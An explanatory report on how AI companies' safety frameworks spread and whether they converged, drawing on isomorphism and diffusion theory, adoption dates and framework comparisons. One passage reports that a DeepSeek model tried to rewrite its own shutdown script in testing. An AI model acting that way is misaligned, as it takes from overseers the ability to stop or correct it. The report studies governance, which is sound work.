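# How AI safety frameworks spread across companies and countries, and whether they converged in substance

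## What safety frameworks are and how theories explain the spread of rules

A safety framework is a published company policy on how the company identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that could act on their own in dangerous ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, piloted the first such policy that September. At an AI summit in South Korea in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks, a pledge known as the Seoul commitments. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December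 2025. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one.

There are three main explanations for the spread of safety frameworks. Companies may have learned from one another how to manage a new kind of risk, they may have copied a form that made them look responsible, or governments may have pushed them into adopting frameworks. A company that learned something from a rival's framework has its own reason to keep to the policy, but one that copied the form or gave in to pressure may keep to it only while somebody is checking.

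### One commitment, step by step

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a fairly clear example, on biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI starts from a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to a catastrophe. Here, a person with some basic technical training but no expertise in weapons uses the model to create a known biological or chemical threat. The capability threshold sets how much help is too much, and OpenAI puts its "High" threshold at the point where the model gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance". "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the novice with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021,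 so a model that only restates what those tools would have turned up does not meet the threshold.

Testers then have to find out whether the model can give this help, but without letting anyone make a weapon during the test. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, by running trials of how much it helped novices, checking whether it could automate the acquisition of a pathogen, and measuring its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of questions about laboratory biology. Good testers also try to draw out everything the model can do, which the field calls elicitation, because a model will look safer than it is if they prompt it badly.

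If the results put the model at High, OpenAI commits to suitable security controls while it develops the model, and to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. The next threshold up, "Critical," is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a human. At Critical, the safeguards apply during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

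Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, put the same logic in general terms. A company needs measurable proxies for danger (*r*) and for how well its safeguards work (*c*), and it sets a threshold for each, *r\** and *c\**. If *r* ≥ *r\**, the company must achieve *c* ≥ *c\** or pause development or deployment until it can. Ideally, the company sets the thresholds so that the remaining risk stays under a tolerance it has stated in advance, and leaves a safety margin below *r\** because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

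OpenAI's High threshold falls well short of that ideal. "Meaningful" and "sufficiently" are not defined numerically, so OpenAI itself judges both whether the "if" has come true and whether the "then" is satisfied. This is typical of safety frameworks and makes them hard to compare, because two companies can publish nearly the same sentence and take on quite different obligations.

Around the if-then core, METR lists nine usual parts:

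- capability thresholds
- security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, and the thing a thief would want)
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- full elicitation during evaluations
- a schedule for evaluations
- internal and external accountability
- a procedure for updating the policy

Stelling and colleagues sort much the same material under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Not every framework has every part. METR found no capability thresholds, as it defines them, in three of the twelve frameworks, those of the Korean internet company Naver, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA, so these three lack the "if" of an if-then commitment.

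The documents also go by many names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, and the coding start-up Magic an AGI Readiness Policy. Meta has a Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, a Frontier AI Safety Framework. Naver has an AI Safety Framework, Cohere a Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, xAI a Risk Management Framework, and NVIDIA a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Nine of the twelve titles contain "framework" and seven contain "frontier". The titles look related, and social scientists have argued for decades about how such similarities arise.

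### Why organisations grow alike

The classic account in sociology is *The Iron Cage Revisited* by DiMaggio and Powell (2000), a reprint of their 1983 article. They argued that, paradoxically, once organisations form a recognisable field, the people who run them make them more and more similar through rational efforts to change their own organisations. DiMaggio and Powell called this isomorphism and distinguished three processes behind it. Coercive isomorphism comes from outside pressure, above all from the state. Mimetic isomorphism occurs under uncertainty, when an organisation that does not know what works copies a respected peer. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, because people with the same training and professional standards build the same structures wherever they work.

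They also proposed conditions that should make organisations more alike, including dependence on a central source of resources, ambiguous goals, uncertain technology and a high degree of professionalisation. A company writing its first safety framework plausibly meets all of these conditions, because it needs the goodwill of a few large governments, has little proof of which tests and safeguards work, and hires its safety staff from a small field.

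All three processes can spread a practice whether or not it is any good. Later sociologists emphasised this point, and it underlies the sceptical reading of safety frameworks, which is that companies adopted the outward form to gain legitimacy (ceremonial adoption) and left a gap between policy and practice (decoupling).

Boxenbaum points out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated isomorphism as a cause of spread, although DiMaggio and Powell meant it as a possible result. An explanation of why frameworks spread must therefore name the pressure, copying or professional norm involved, not just "isomorphism". Beckert (2010) argues in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that the same mechanisms can also make organisations less alike. For example, if two governments used coercion to impose different demands on their own companies, the companies' frameworks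 would diverge.

### Four ways a policy spreads

Political scientists have asked why governments adopt the same policies in waves. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, say diffusion occurs when other countries' earlier choices systematically influence a government's own choice, sometimes through international organisations or private actors. Any claim of diffusion has to reject their null hypothesis that each government decides independently.

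*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) explains the spread of policies through four mechanisms: learning, competition, imitation and coercion. Simmons and colleagues use the same four but call imitation "emulation." Shipan and Volden tracked three types of antismoking law in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and measured each mechanism separately.

Learning means that other people's experience changes one's beliefs about what works. In the version economists use, a decision-maker gives each hypothesis *H* a probability and revises it with every new batch of data *D*:

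P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*)

A hypothesis becomes more credible to the extent that it made the observed data likely. Simmons and colleagues stress that this process is not guaranteed to lead to the truth. They cite Lee and Strang's research on public employment cuts, which found that governments acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

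The formula implies that the absence of a catastrophe so far should barely change beliefs about whether safety frameworks work, because it is about equally likely either way. Companies can still learn more modest things from one another, such as which tests give usable results and how much a safeguard costs. Shipan and Volden faced a milder form of this problem because they could not observe how well a law worked in each city. They measured the opportunity to learn by the share of a state's population already living under local restrictions. They defended this measure on the grounds that cities rarely repealed these laws and that public-health research supported them. They concede that without such evidence, which safety frameworks lack, it would be harder to say exactly what cities learn from each other.

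Competition affects the spread of rules because adopting one can put a city or company at a disadvantage or an advantage against its rivals. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners could go to a neighbouring town with no ban. Shipan and Volden measured this pressure by dividing the population of cities within ten miles that lack the law by the city's own population. A small town beside a city five times its size scores 5.0 and the city scores 0.2, which reflects how much more the town has to lose. An AI company that delays a model to add safeguards runs a similar risk of losing customers to a rival that does not. Some companies address this risk in their safety policies with a competitor clause, which lets them relax or withhold a safeguard because rivals do not apply it. But competition can also raise standards if customers, recruits or investors favour the more careful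 company.

In learning, an adopter looks at an action and its consequences, whereas in imitation it looks at the actor and wants to resemble it. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot burner after seeing someone touch it, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city had already adopted the law, controlling for learning and competition. They expected the effect to be quick and brief because an imitator does not wait for results, and the data supported this. Larger cities relied on imitation less than small ones.

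Coercion requires an actor with power over the adopter. It can be direct, as when a lender attaches conditions to a loan, or soft, as when a dominant country sets a standard that others find easiest to accept. Simmons and colleagues set a demanding test for coercion, which requires identifying the coercing actor, showing that it wanted the policy, and tracing the channel of influence. In Shipan and Volden's data, coercion makes a local law less likely when a state law already covers a city or forbids the city to act. Coercion would normally make adoption by companies more likely, since a statute like California's obliges each of them to publish a document.

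The sociologists' list and the political scientists' list partly overlap. Coercive isomorphism and coercion are essentially the same, and mimetic isomorphism is close to imitation. Normative isomorphism has no single counterpart. Simmons and colleagues place communities of experts partly under learning, where experts spread knowledge about what works, and partly under emulation, where they campaign for a norm. DiMaggio and Powell left competition and learning from results out of their three processes because they argued that the main force making organisations alike had moved from the market to the state and the professions.

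The boundaries between these mechanisms are also unclear. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that the less information a learner uses, the more learning resembles emulation. If a small company adopts a framework because Anthropic has one, and assumes that Anthropic must know what it is doing, it is hard to say whether the company is learning or emulating.

### Similar texts without diffusion

Convergence is growing similarity between policies, whether or not diffusion caused it. Gilardi (2016) treats it as distinct from diffusion but useful to study alongside it. Either can occur without the other. A company may publish a framework because a rival did but fill it with quite different content, which is diffusion with little convergence. Companies may also write similar texts without influencing one another.

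The passages on biological weapons show how hard it is to tell the two apart from the texts alone. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's a "novice" with basic relevant training, one of Microsoft's a medium-skilled person with, for example, a science or engineering education, and G42's someone with "only introductory biology experience". The later writers may have copied the earlier ones. But the companies also face a common problem, and anyone who thinks about it for long will worry about attackers who have so far been held back by a lack of expertise. A common adviser could also have suggested the same type of attacker to several companies. The descriptions may also be similar because there are few ways to describe a person who knows a little biology.

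A shared adviser can make companies' frameworks similar with or without diffusion. Taking one company's template to the next counts as diffusion under the definition of Simmons and colleagues, which allows for private go-betweens. But if the adviser works out a template alone and gives it to every client, the texts will be similar even though no client has responded to another.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) tests for convergence in a related area, the public lists in which governments disclose their own uses of AI. Das and Guha recorded which of 23 types of information each list asks for, then measured the similarity of every pair of lists as the number of types both include divided by the number that at least one includes. If lists were converging through contact, pairs from the same years or the same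 region might be more alike. The lists shared a core of descriptive information, but Das and Guha found no significant convergence over time and no clear regional clusters. They argue that even a positive result would not have identified a mechanism. Identifying one requires evidence of links between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or membership of the same professional network.

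No published study appears to have applied isomorphism or the four diffusion mechanisms to company safety frameworks, though related work draws on both ideas. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses diffusion theory to forecast how far the EU's AI rules would spread, both through companies that sell one compliant product everywhere and through governments that copy the law. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) suggests mimetic isomorphism as one reason AI companies tell similar stories about the future, but does not use it to explain their safety policies.

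Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' frameworks with what the companies said they had changed, and tested two theories of why some changes go unmentioned. If the cause is specialisation, with each employee seeing only part of the whole, omissions should be uneven but should not favour one direction. If companies are decoupling what they display from what they practise, they should disclose less about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. The companies' accounts did not fully identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings, which fits decoupling better. Language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The study covers what companies do with a framework once they have one, and does not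 address where they got it.

### What each explanation predicts

The theories were developed for governments and for organisations in general, so they apply to AI companies by analogy. They also predict different things. The table separates competition from learning because a company may respond to a rival without believing that the rival's policy works. It also adds shared advisers and the null hypothesis of independent choice.

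| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Later revisions | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Gradual, as earlier frameworks yield experience; lasts for years | Selective borrowing, with reasons for departures | Follow new evidence, towards stricter or looser rules | Tests and safeguards change along with the text |
| Competition | Soon after a direct rival moves, if the market rewards it; slow if safeguards cost sales | Clauses that tie safeguards to what rivals do | Match rivals' revisions, up or down | Lasts while rivals do the same |
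| Copying for legitimacy | A quick burst after a prominent company adopts, then little; small companies follow large ones | Familiar headings and terms, vague duties | Rare, or quiet weakening inside an unchanged form | Little change |
| Government pressure | Clusters around summits, deadlines and laws | Close to official texts | Follow changes in law or in political mood | Goes as far as enforcement goes |
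| Shared advisers and professional norms | Follows contact with an adviser or a move of staff | The same definitions, even odd ones, across an adviser's clients | Parallel changes after new advice | Similar test methods and outside testers |
| Independent response to a common problem | Each company acts when its own models come near the danger | Same risks, different words | Follow the company's own test results | Fits the company's own risks |

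Timing is probably the weakest of these tests. The first frameworks, the Seoul summit and a steep rise in what models could do all fell within a short period, so nearly every row would lead us to expect a cluster of adoptions in 2024 and 2025. Wording is better evidence when companies share an arbitrary detail. Two companies may each decide to test for cyberattacks because it is sensible, but they are unlikely to choose the same arbitrary number by chance. Zhu gives an example that leaves little doubt about the source. In a separate compliance document, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update, in wording that follows California's statute almost word for word.

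Revisions need more careful interpretation, because a company that loosens a rule may have adopted it only for display, or may have learned that a precaution was useless or a threshold badly placed. It matters whether the company gives evidence for the change and whether the change came soon after a rival's. The company's conduct would best distinguish learning from copying, but it is the hardest thing for outsiders to observe.

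Twelve companies are also too few to separate the four mechanisms statistically, so the evidence has to come from particular clauses, dates and people. Even with 675 cities, three policies and 25 years of data, Shipan and Volden warned that a city can learn from a neighbour's law, feel threatened by it and be tempted to copy it, all at once.

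## Which companies adopted frameworks, when, and which did not

At least thirteen companies had published a safety framework by early December 2026. METR had counted twelve a year earlier, seven of which came out around the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the thirteenth on 3 December 2026. Eight companies that had promised a framework in time for the Paris summit still had none when METR counted, and several of the largest Chinese developers never made the promise.

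### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) from China. All sixteen agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

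The text has eight numbered undertakings, and the first four contain the if-then logic. A company must assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it commits not to develop or deploy the model. The remaining four undertakings require the company to keep improving its ability to do these things, assign responsibility internally, be open with the public, and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

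The commitments are fairly demanding about thresholds. Companies are supposed to take advice from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, explain how they chose each threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the text contains no numbers, no body to judge whether a framework is good enough, and no penalty for missing the deadline.

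It also defines frontier AI narrowly, as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose models are less capable than these could therefore argue that most of the undertakings do not yet apply to it. On a natural reading, the promise to publish a framework by the French summit has no such exception.

The list later grew from sixteen companies to twenty. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one update, which added organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The four additions were Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax, based on a comparison of the original sixteen with the signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents. These four may have agreed to the commitments some time before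 the page changed.

### Dates of first publication

METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, dates OpenAI's to 2023 and Google DeepMind's to 2024. It treats all three frameworks as models for the Seoul commitments. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates Naver's framework to 2024 and Amazon's to 2025. The table gives the month of first posting where it is reasonably clear, and a less precise date otherwise.

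| Company | Home country | First framework | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | Original signatory |
| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 | Original signatory |
| Google DeepMind | Britain (owned by Google) | May 2024, days before the summit | Original signatory, as Google |
| Magic | United States | Mid-2024 | Later signatory |
| Naver | South Korea | Mid-2024 | Original signatory |
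| Meta | United States | February 2025 | Original signatory |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | February 2025 | Original signatory |
| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | Original signatory |
| Microsoft | United States | February 2025 | Original signatory |
| Amazon | United States | February 2025 | Original signatory |
| xAI | United States | February 2025 as a draft; full version August 2025 | Original signatory |
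| NVIDIA | United States | Early 2025 | Later signatory |
| DeepSeek | China | 3 December 2026 | Never signed |

Added up by period, the dates give this adoption curve:

| Period | New frameworks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to the Seoul summit | 3 | 3 |
| Seoul summit to January 2025 | 2 | 5 |
| Early 2025, around the Paris deadline | 7 | 12 |
| Rest of 2025 | 0 | 12 |
| 2026 | At least 1 | At least 13 |

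An error of a month or two in the dates for Magic, Naver or NVIDIA would hardly change the overall timeline. Only nine of the twelve frameworks were first published after the Seoul summit, although Stelling and colleagues describe all twelve as following it.

### What the clustering says about cause

The deadline almost certainly affected when companies published in the early 2025 burst. Meta, Cohere, G42 and Amazon had models of very different strength and sold them to different customers. If each had waited until its own tests came out badly, the four would be unlikely to have published in the same month.

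It is less clear whether the pledge affected companies' decisions to publish at all. A company that was going to write a framework anyway had good reason to delay publishing it until a summit, when ministers and journalists would notice. Signing was also voluntary, so the signatories were probably already the companies most willing to write a framework. Isolating the pledge's effect would require a similar group of companies that nobody asked to sign, and none exists.

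Signing the pledge did not guarantee that a company would publish a framework. By METR's count, seven of the thirteen original signatories without a framework when they signed had published one, or nine of seventeen including the four later signatories. Nor was the pledge necessary, because Anthropic and OpenAI published months before it existed. Google DeepMind is weaker evidence of this, since it published only days before the Seoul summit and may well have timed its framework for it. Magic also complicates the idea that the summit led companies to publish, because its framework came out about half a year before its name appeared on the British government's list.

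Nine of the eleven American signatories (counting Google as American) had a framework by December 2025, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. Companies from the same country also differed. G42 and Naver published frameworks, Naver's covering severe risks, while the Technology Innovation Institute, in the same city as G42, and Naver's compatriot Samsung did not. Mistral, France's leading AI company, missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris. Any pressure the host governments applied was not enough to get their own national champions to comply.

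Either government pressure or copying for legitimacy could explain the burst of adoptions, so the timing does not distinguish between them. Learning explains it less well, since learning should lead to more gradual adoption. The pause during the rest of 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only eight signatories had yet to adopt a framework, and some of them had reasons to hold back that were unrelated to how policies spread.

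### The signatories without a framework

METR's index lists six signatories with no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It lists IBM and Samsung as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for on-device AI, which covers models small enough to run on a phone or other appliance. Such models fall well outside what the Seoul text calls frontier AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight companies, including all three Chinese signatories, as having failed to honour their commitment.

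Including Inflection on that list is slightly unfair. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites an Inflection page called "Our policy on frontier safety", so the company did publish something on the subject, though METR does not count it as a framework. Inflection had also largely stopped competing to build frontier models before it signed. Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024, and the remaining company turned to business software. 01.AI stepped back from training the largest models in early 2025, at about the time it joined the commitments.

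Mistral and Zhipu do not have that excuse, because both still develop large general-purpose models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no published framework at Zhipu, more than a year after the deadline, and told Mistral to publish one. Zhipu has since changed how it releases models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the company carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages, but this does not commit Zhipu to doing the same with its next model.

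METR's entry remains the best evidence for MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, and nothing suggests that either has published a framework since. A company could have a private framework, but that would not meet the Seoul promise to publish one. Mistral, for example, may have to give one to the EU's AI Office because it signed the EU's code of practice in 2025.

### Companies outside the pledge

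DeepSeek's policy is unusual because the company never signed the Seoul commitments, whereas all twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list had. As recently as June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek had no published framework and gave it an F for that part of the index.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes how it sorts unreleased models into three tiers, separately for each of the four areas:

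- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek may release it, weights included, after the ordinary safety assessments.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled channels. DeepSeek must analyse it against its red lines, add safeguards and get approval from a new ethics committee of at least seven members.
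- **L3:** the model matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and only with written records.

This counts as a safety framework, and it sets conditions that trigger required actions. But DeepSeek's baselines move whenever a competitor releases something stronger, whereas OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If a rival published the weights of a better hacking model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval, without having become any less capable. There is a sensible argument that a model weaker than what attackers can already download adds little danger, but this approach lets a careless rival loosen the rule for everyone who measures risk this way.

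Other large Chinese developers have moved towards safety testing without publishing a framework. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were published by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, although the companies may have tested them privately.

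Thorbecke sees a change in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed. None of the measures Thorbecke describes amounts to a framework, in which a company sets out in advance what it will do about models it has not built yet. Tencent's system card covers one finished model, and the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework at Alibaba in June.

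Moonshot, a younger Beijing start-up, has come closer. It removed cyber-related data from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model and said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This one-sentence if-then commitment covers a single risk, and Moonshot has published no test for where the frontier lies. Two younger Western laboratories founded after the Seoul summit, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, were not on METR's December 2025 list.

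### Why companies held out

The narrow definition of frontier AI gives companies with less advanced models an excuse not to publish a safety framework, which probably explains much of why IBM, Samsung, Inflection and 01.AI did not. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Naver, Cohere and G42 were not building the world's most advanced models either, and they published frameworks. METR even offers a sample text called "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI". Companies behind the frontier seem to see a framework as optional and decide on other grounds whether to publish one.

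Open weights are a more serious obstacle. Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute have all released models for anyone to download. Of METR's six, only Inflection did not make a practice of this. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that once DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it loses much of its control over how people use the model, and the guardrails on its servers do not apply to downloaded copies. A dangerous-capability threshold is therefore more burdensome for an open-weight developer, because it has fewer safeguards to offer and may have to withhold the weights.

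Releasing open weights makes a framework harder to adopt, which may explain a delay or a different kind of framework, but it is a poor reason for having none. Meta had built its reputation on open weights when it published its framework in 2025. DeepSeek addressed the difficulty by approving downloadable weights separately from its web and programming services. It also tests candidates for open release with the safeguards used in those services switched off, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

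There is little direct evidence about how cost affected adoption. Writing a framework is cheap, particularly with free templates, and if a small start-up like Magic could afford it, so could IBM and Samsung. Running good tests and delaying a profitable model are expensive, but a company can write a framework that defers those costs. Magic promised in its policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, to develop detailed tests of dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models, so it could publish the policy before paying for the tests. Cost is therefore more likely to make frameworks vague than to stop companies from publishing them.

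Disbelief in the risk fits Mistral best as a reason for not having a framework. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk and at times dismiss it. Mistral still signed a pledge about severe risks in 2024, so disbelief did not stop it from making promises. Having a framework also does not prove that a company believes in the risk. xAI has one, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. In the same index, the institute gave xAI a D for safety frameworks, just above the D- it gave Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, which had published none.

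That odd result comes partly from reliance on the state, the reason that matters most for the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership, and it criticises them for deferring to government guidance on the most extreme risks. Official guidance has grown. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, includes principles for grading risks, guidelines for developing models and an appendix on managing AI agents. Its preface warns that AI may improve itself in ways that people cannot foresee or control. A company that expects the state to write the rules may see little point in writing its own, and may worry about publishing a threshold that officials later contradict.

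But DeepSeek published its policy about three months after that document appeared, so state guidance does not always stop companies from writing their own policies. It may even prompt them to, by showing which risks officials now take seriously. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that roughly a week before the policy was published, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in testing, 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them. That report is unlikely to have been the main cause, since a twelve-page policy with a new committee behind it probably took longer than a week to prepare. More plausibly, DeepSeek published the policy because it now expects to build models near the frontier, where it can no longer use being behind as an excuse and where releasing weights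 is hardest to defend.

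## The view that leading companies raised one another's standards

Anthropic hoped from the start that its rivals would copy its policy. It wrote in the September 2023 announcement that if frontier laboratories adopted the approach as a standard, it might create a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems, rather than a race to the bottom, in which each cuts safeguards to keep up with the others. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, repeated the hope in City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety*, a week before the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. He wanted competitors to adopt similar policies so that "we'll all be racing to develop technology that's more reliable".

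The race was one part of what Anthropic calls its theory of change. Anthropic (2026) set out the full theory when it reviewed the policy two and a half years later. The company wanted the policy to make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also wanted other companies to introduce similar policies, which might then become industry standards or shape laws. It expected the capability thresholds to create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time the safeguards became too demanding for any one company.

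Anthropic judges that this partly worked. It says that the policy drove its own work on safeguards, that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, and that the ideas helped inform laws in California, New York and the EU. It also says that governments moved slowly and that the thresholds created little agreement, because tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed one. OpenAI took three months to adopt its framework, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than "a few months" suggests.

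Williams and Freund offer outside support for this view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They have no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since much of their article criticises its 2026 rewrite of the policy. But they do not name the companies or say how they know, so the texts of the frameworks are better evidence.

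### The first three frameworks side by side

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a rating | The whole model, at one AI Safety Level | Each risk category, from low to critical, before and after safeguards | Each dangerous capability, against a Critical Capability Level |
| Risks | Misuse (such as biological weapons and cyberattacks); autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
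| When to test | Every 4x in effective compute, and every 3 months | At least every 2x in effective compute, and after major algorithmic breakthroughs | Aims for every 6x in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Protections | Containment measures and deployment measures | Containment measures and deployment mitigations | Security levels 0 to 4 and deployment levels 0 to 3 |
| When to stop | Pause training if containment measures for the next level are not ready | No deployment above "medium" and no further development above "high", after safeguards | Put work on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests |
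| Oversight | A Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves changes to the policy | An advisory group recommends, leadership decides, the board can overrule | No named decision-maker |

All three companies promise to test for dangerous capabilities at set intervals and to tie safeguards to the results. Any sensible policy might do that, so the smaller overlaps are better evidence of copying. Anthropic (2023) separates the risks of "merely possessing" a powerful model from those of its "active use". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divides its safeguards in the same way and in nearly the same words. Both companies also put the financial scale of a catastrophe at hundreds of billions of dollars, though they could reasonably have chosen a different figure.

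The companies' rules for when to test again overlap in a more technical way. All three use multiples of effective compute, a measure of how far a model has advanced that counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Bletchley summit that available computation was growing eightfold a year, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. At that rate, computation alone doubles in four months, quadruples in eight and grows sixfold in a little over ten, so OpenAI's interval is much shorter than the other two.

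The interval between tests matters less than how far the safety buffer exceeds it. Anthropic aimed for its warning tests to go off when a model was still a factor of six short of danger. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) short. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar buffer, but its buffer and interval are both sixfold, which leaves no margin in the worst case. Google seems to have adopted Anthropic's mechanism but made it less cautious. OpenAI gave no figure for a buffer.

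OpenAI made the largest change by scoring each type of risk separately. Anthropic had given each model a single level, in a system modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. OpenAI explained that abilities in different fields may improve at different rates and that separate scores allow more specific safeguards. Google took much the same approach five months later. The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* groups Google's levels with OpenAI's scores and describes Anthropic's levels as broader. Google's two biological thresholds also resemble OpenAI's "high" level, which covers both novices who make known weapons and experts who make new ones. Some of the influence on Google therefore probably came from OpenAI. The table in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) shows that Anthropic also had capability thresholds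 for particular risks by then, so OpenAI and Google may have influenced Anthropic in turn.

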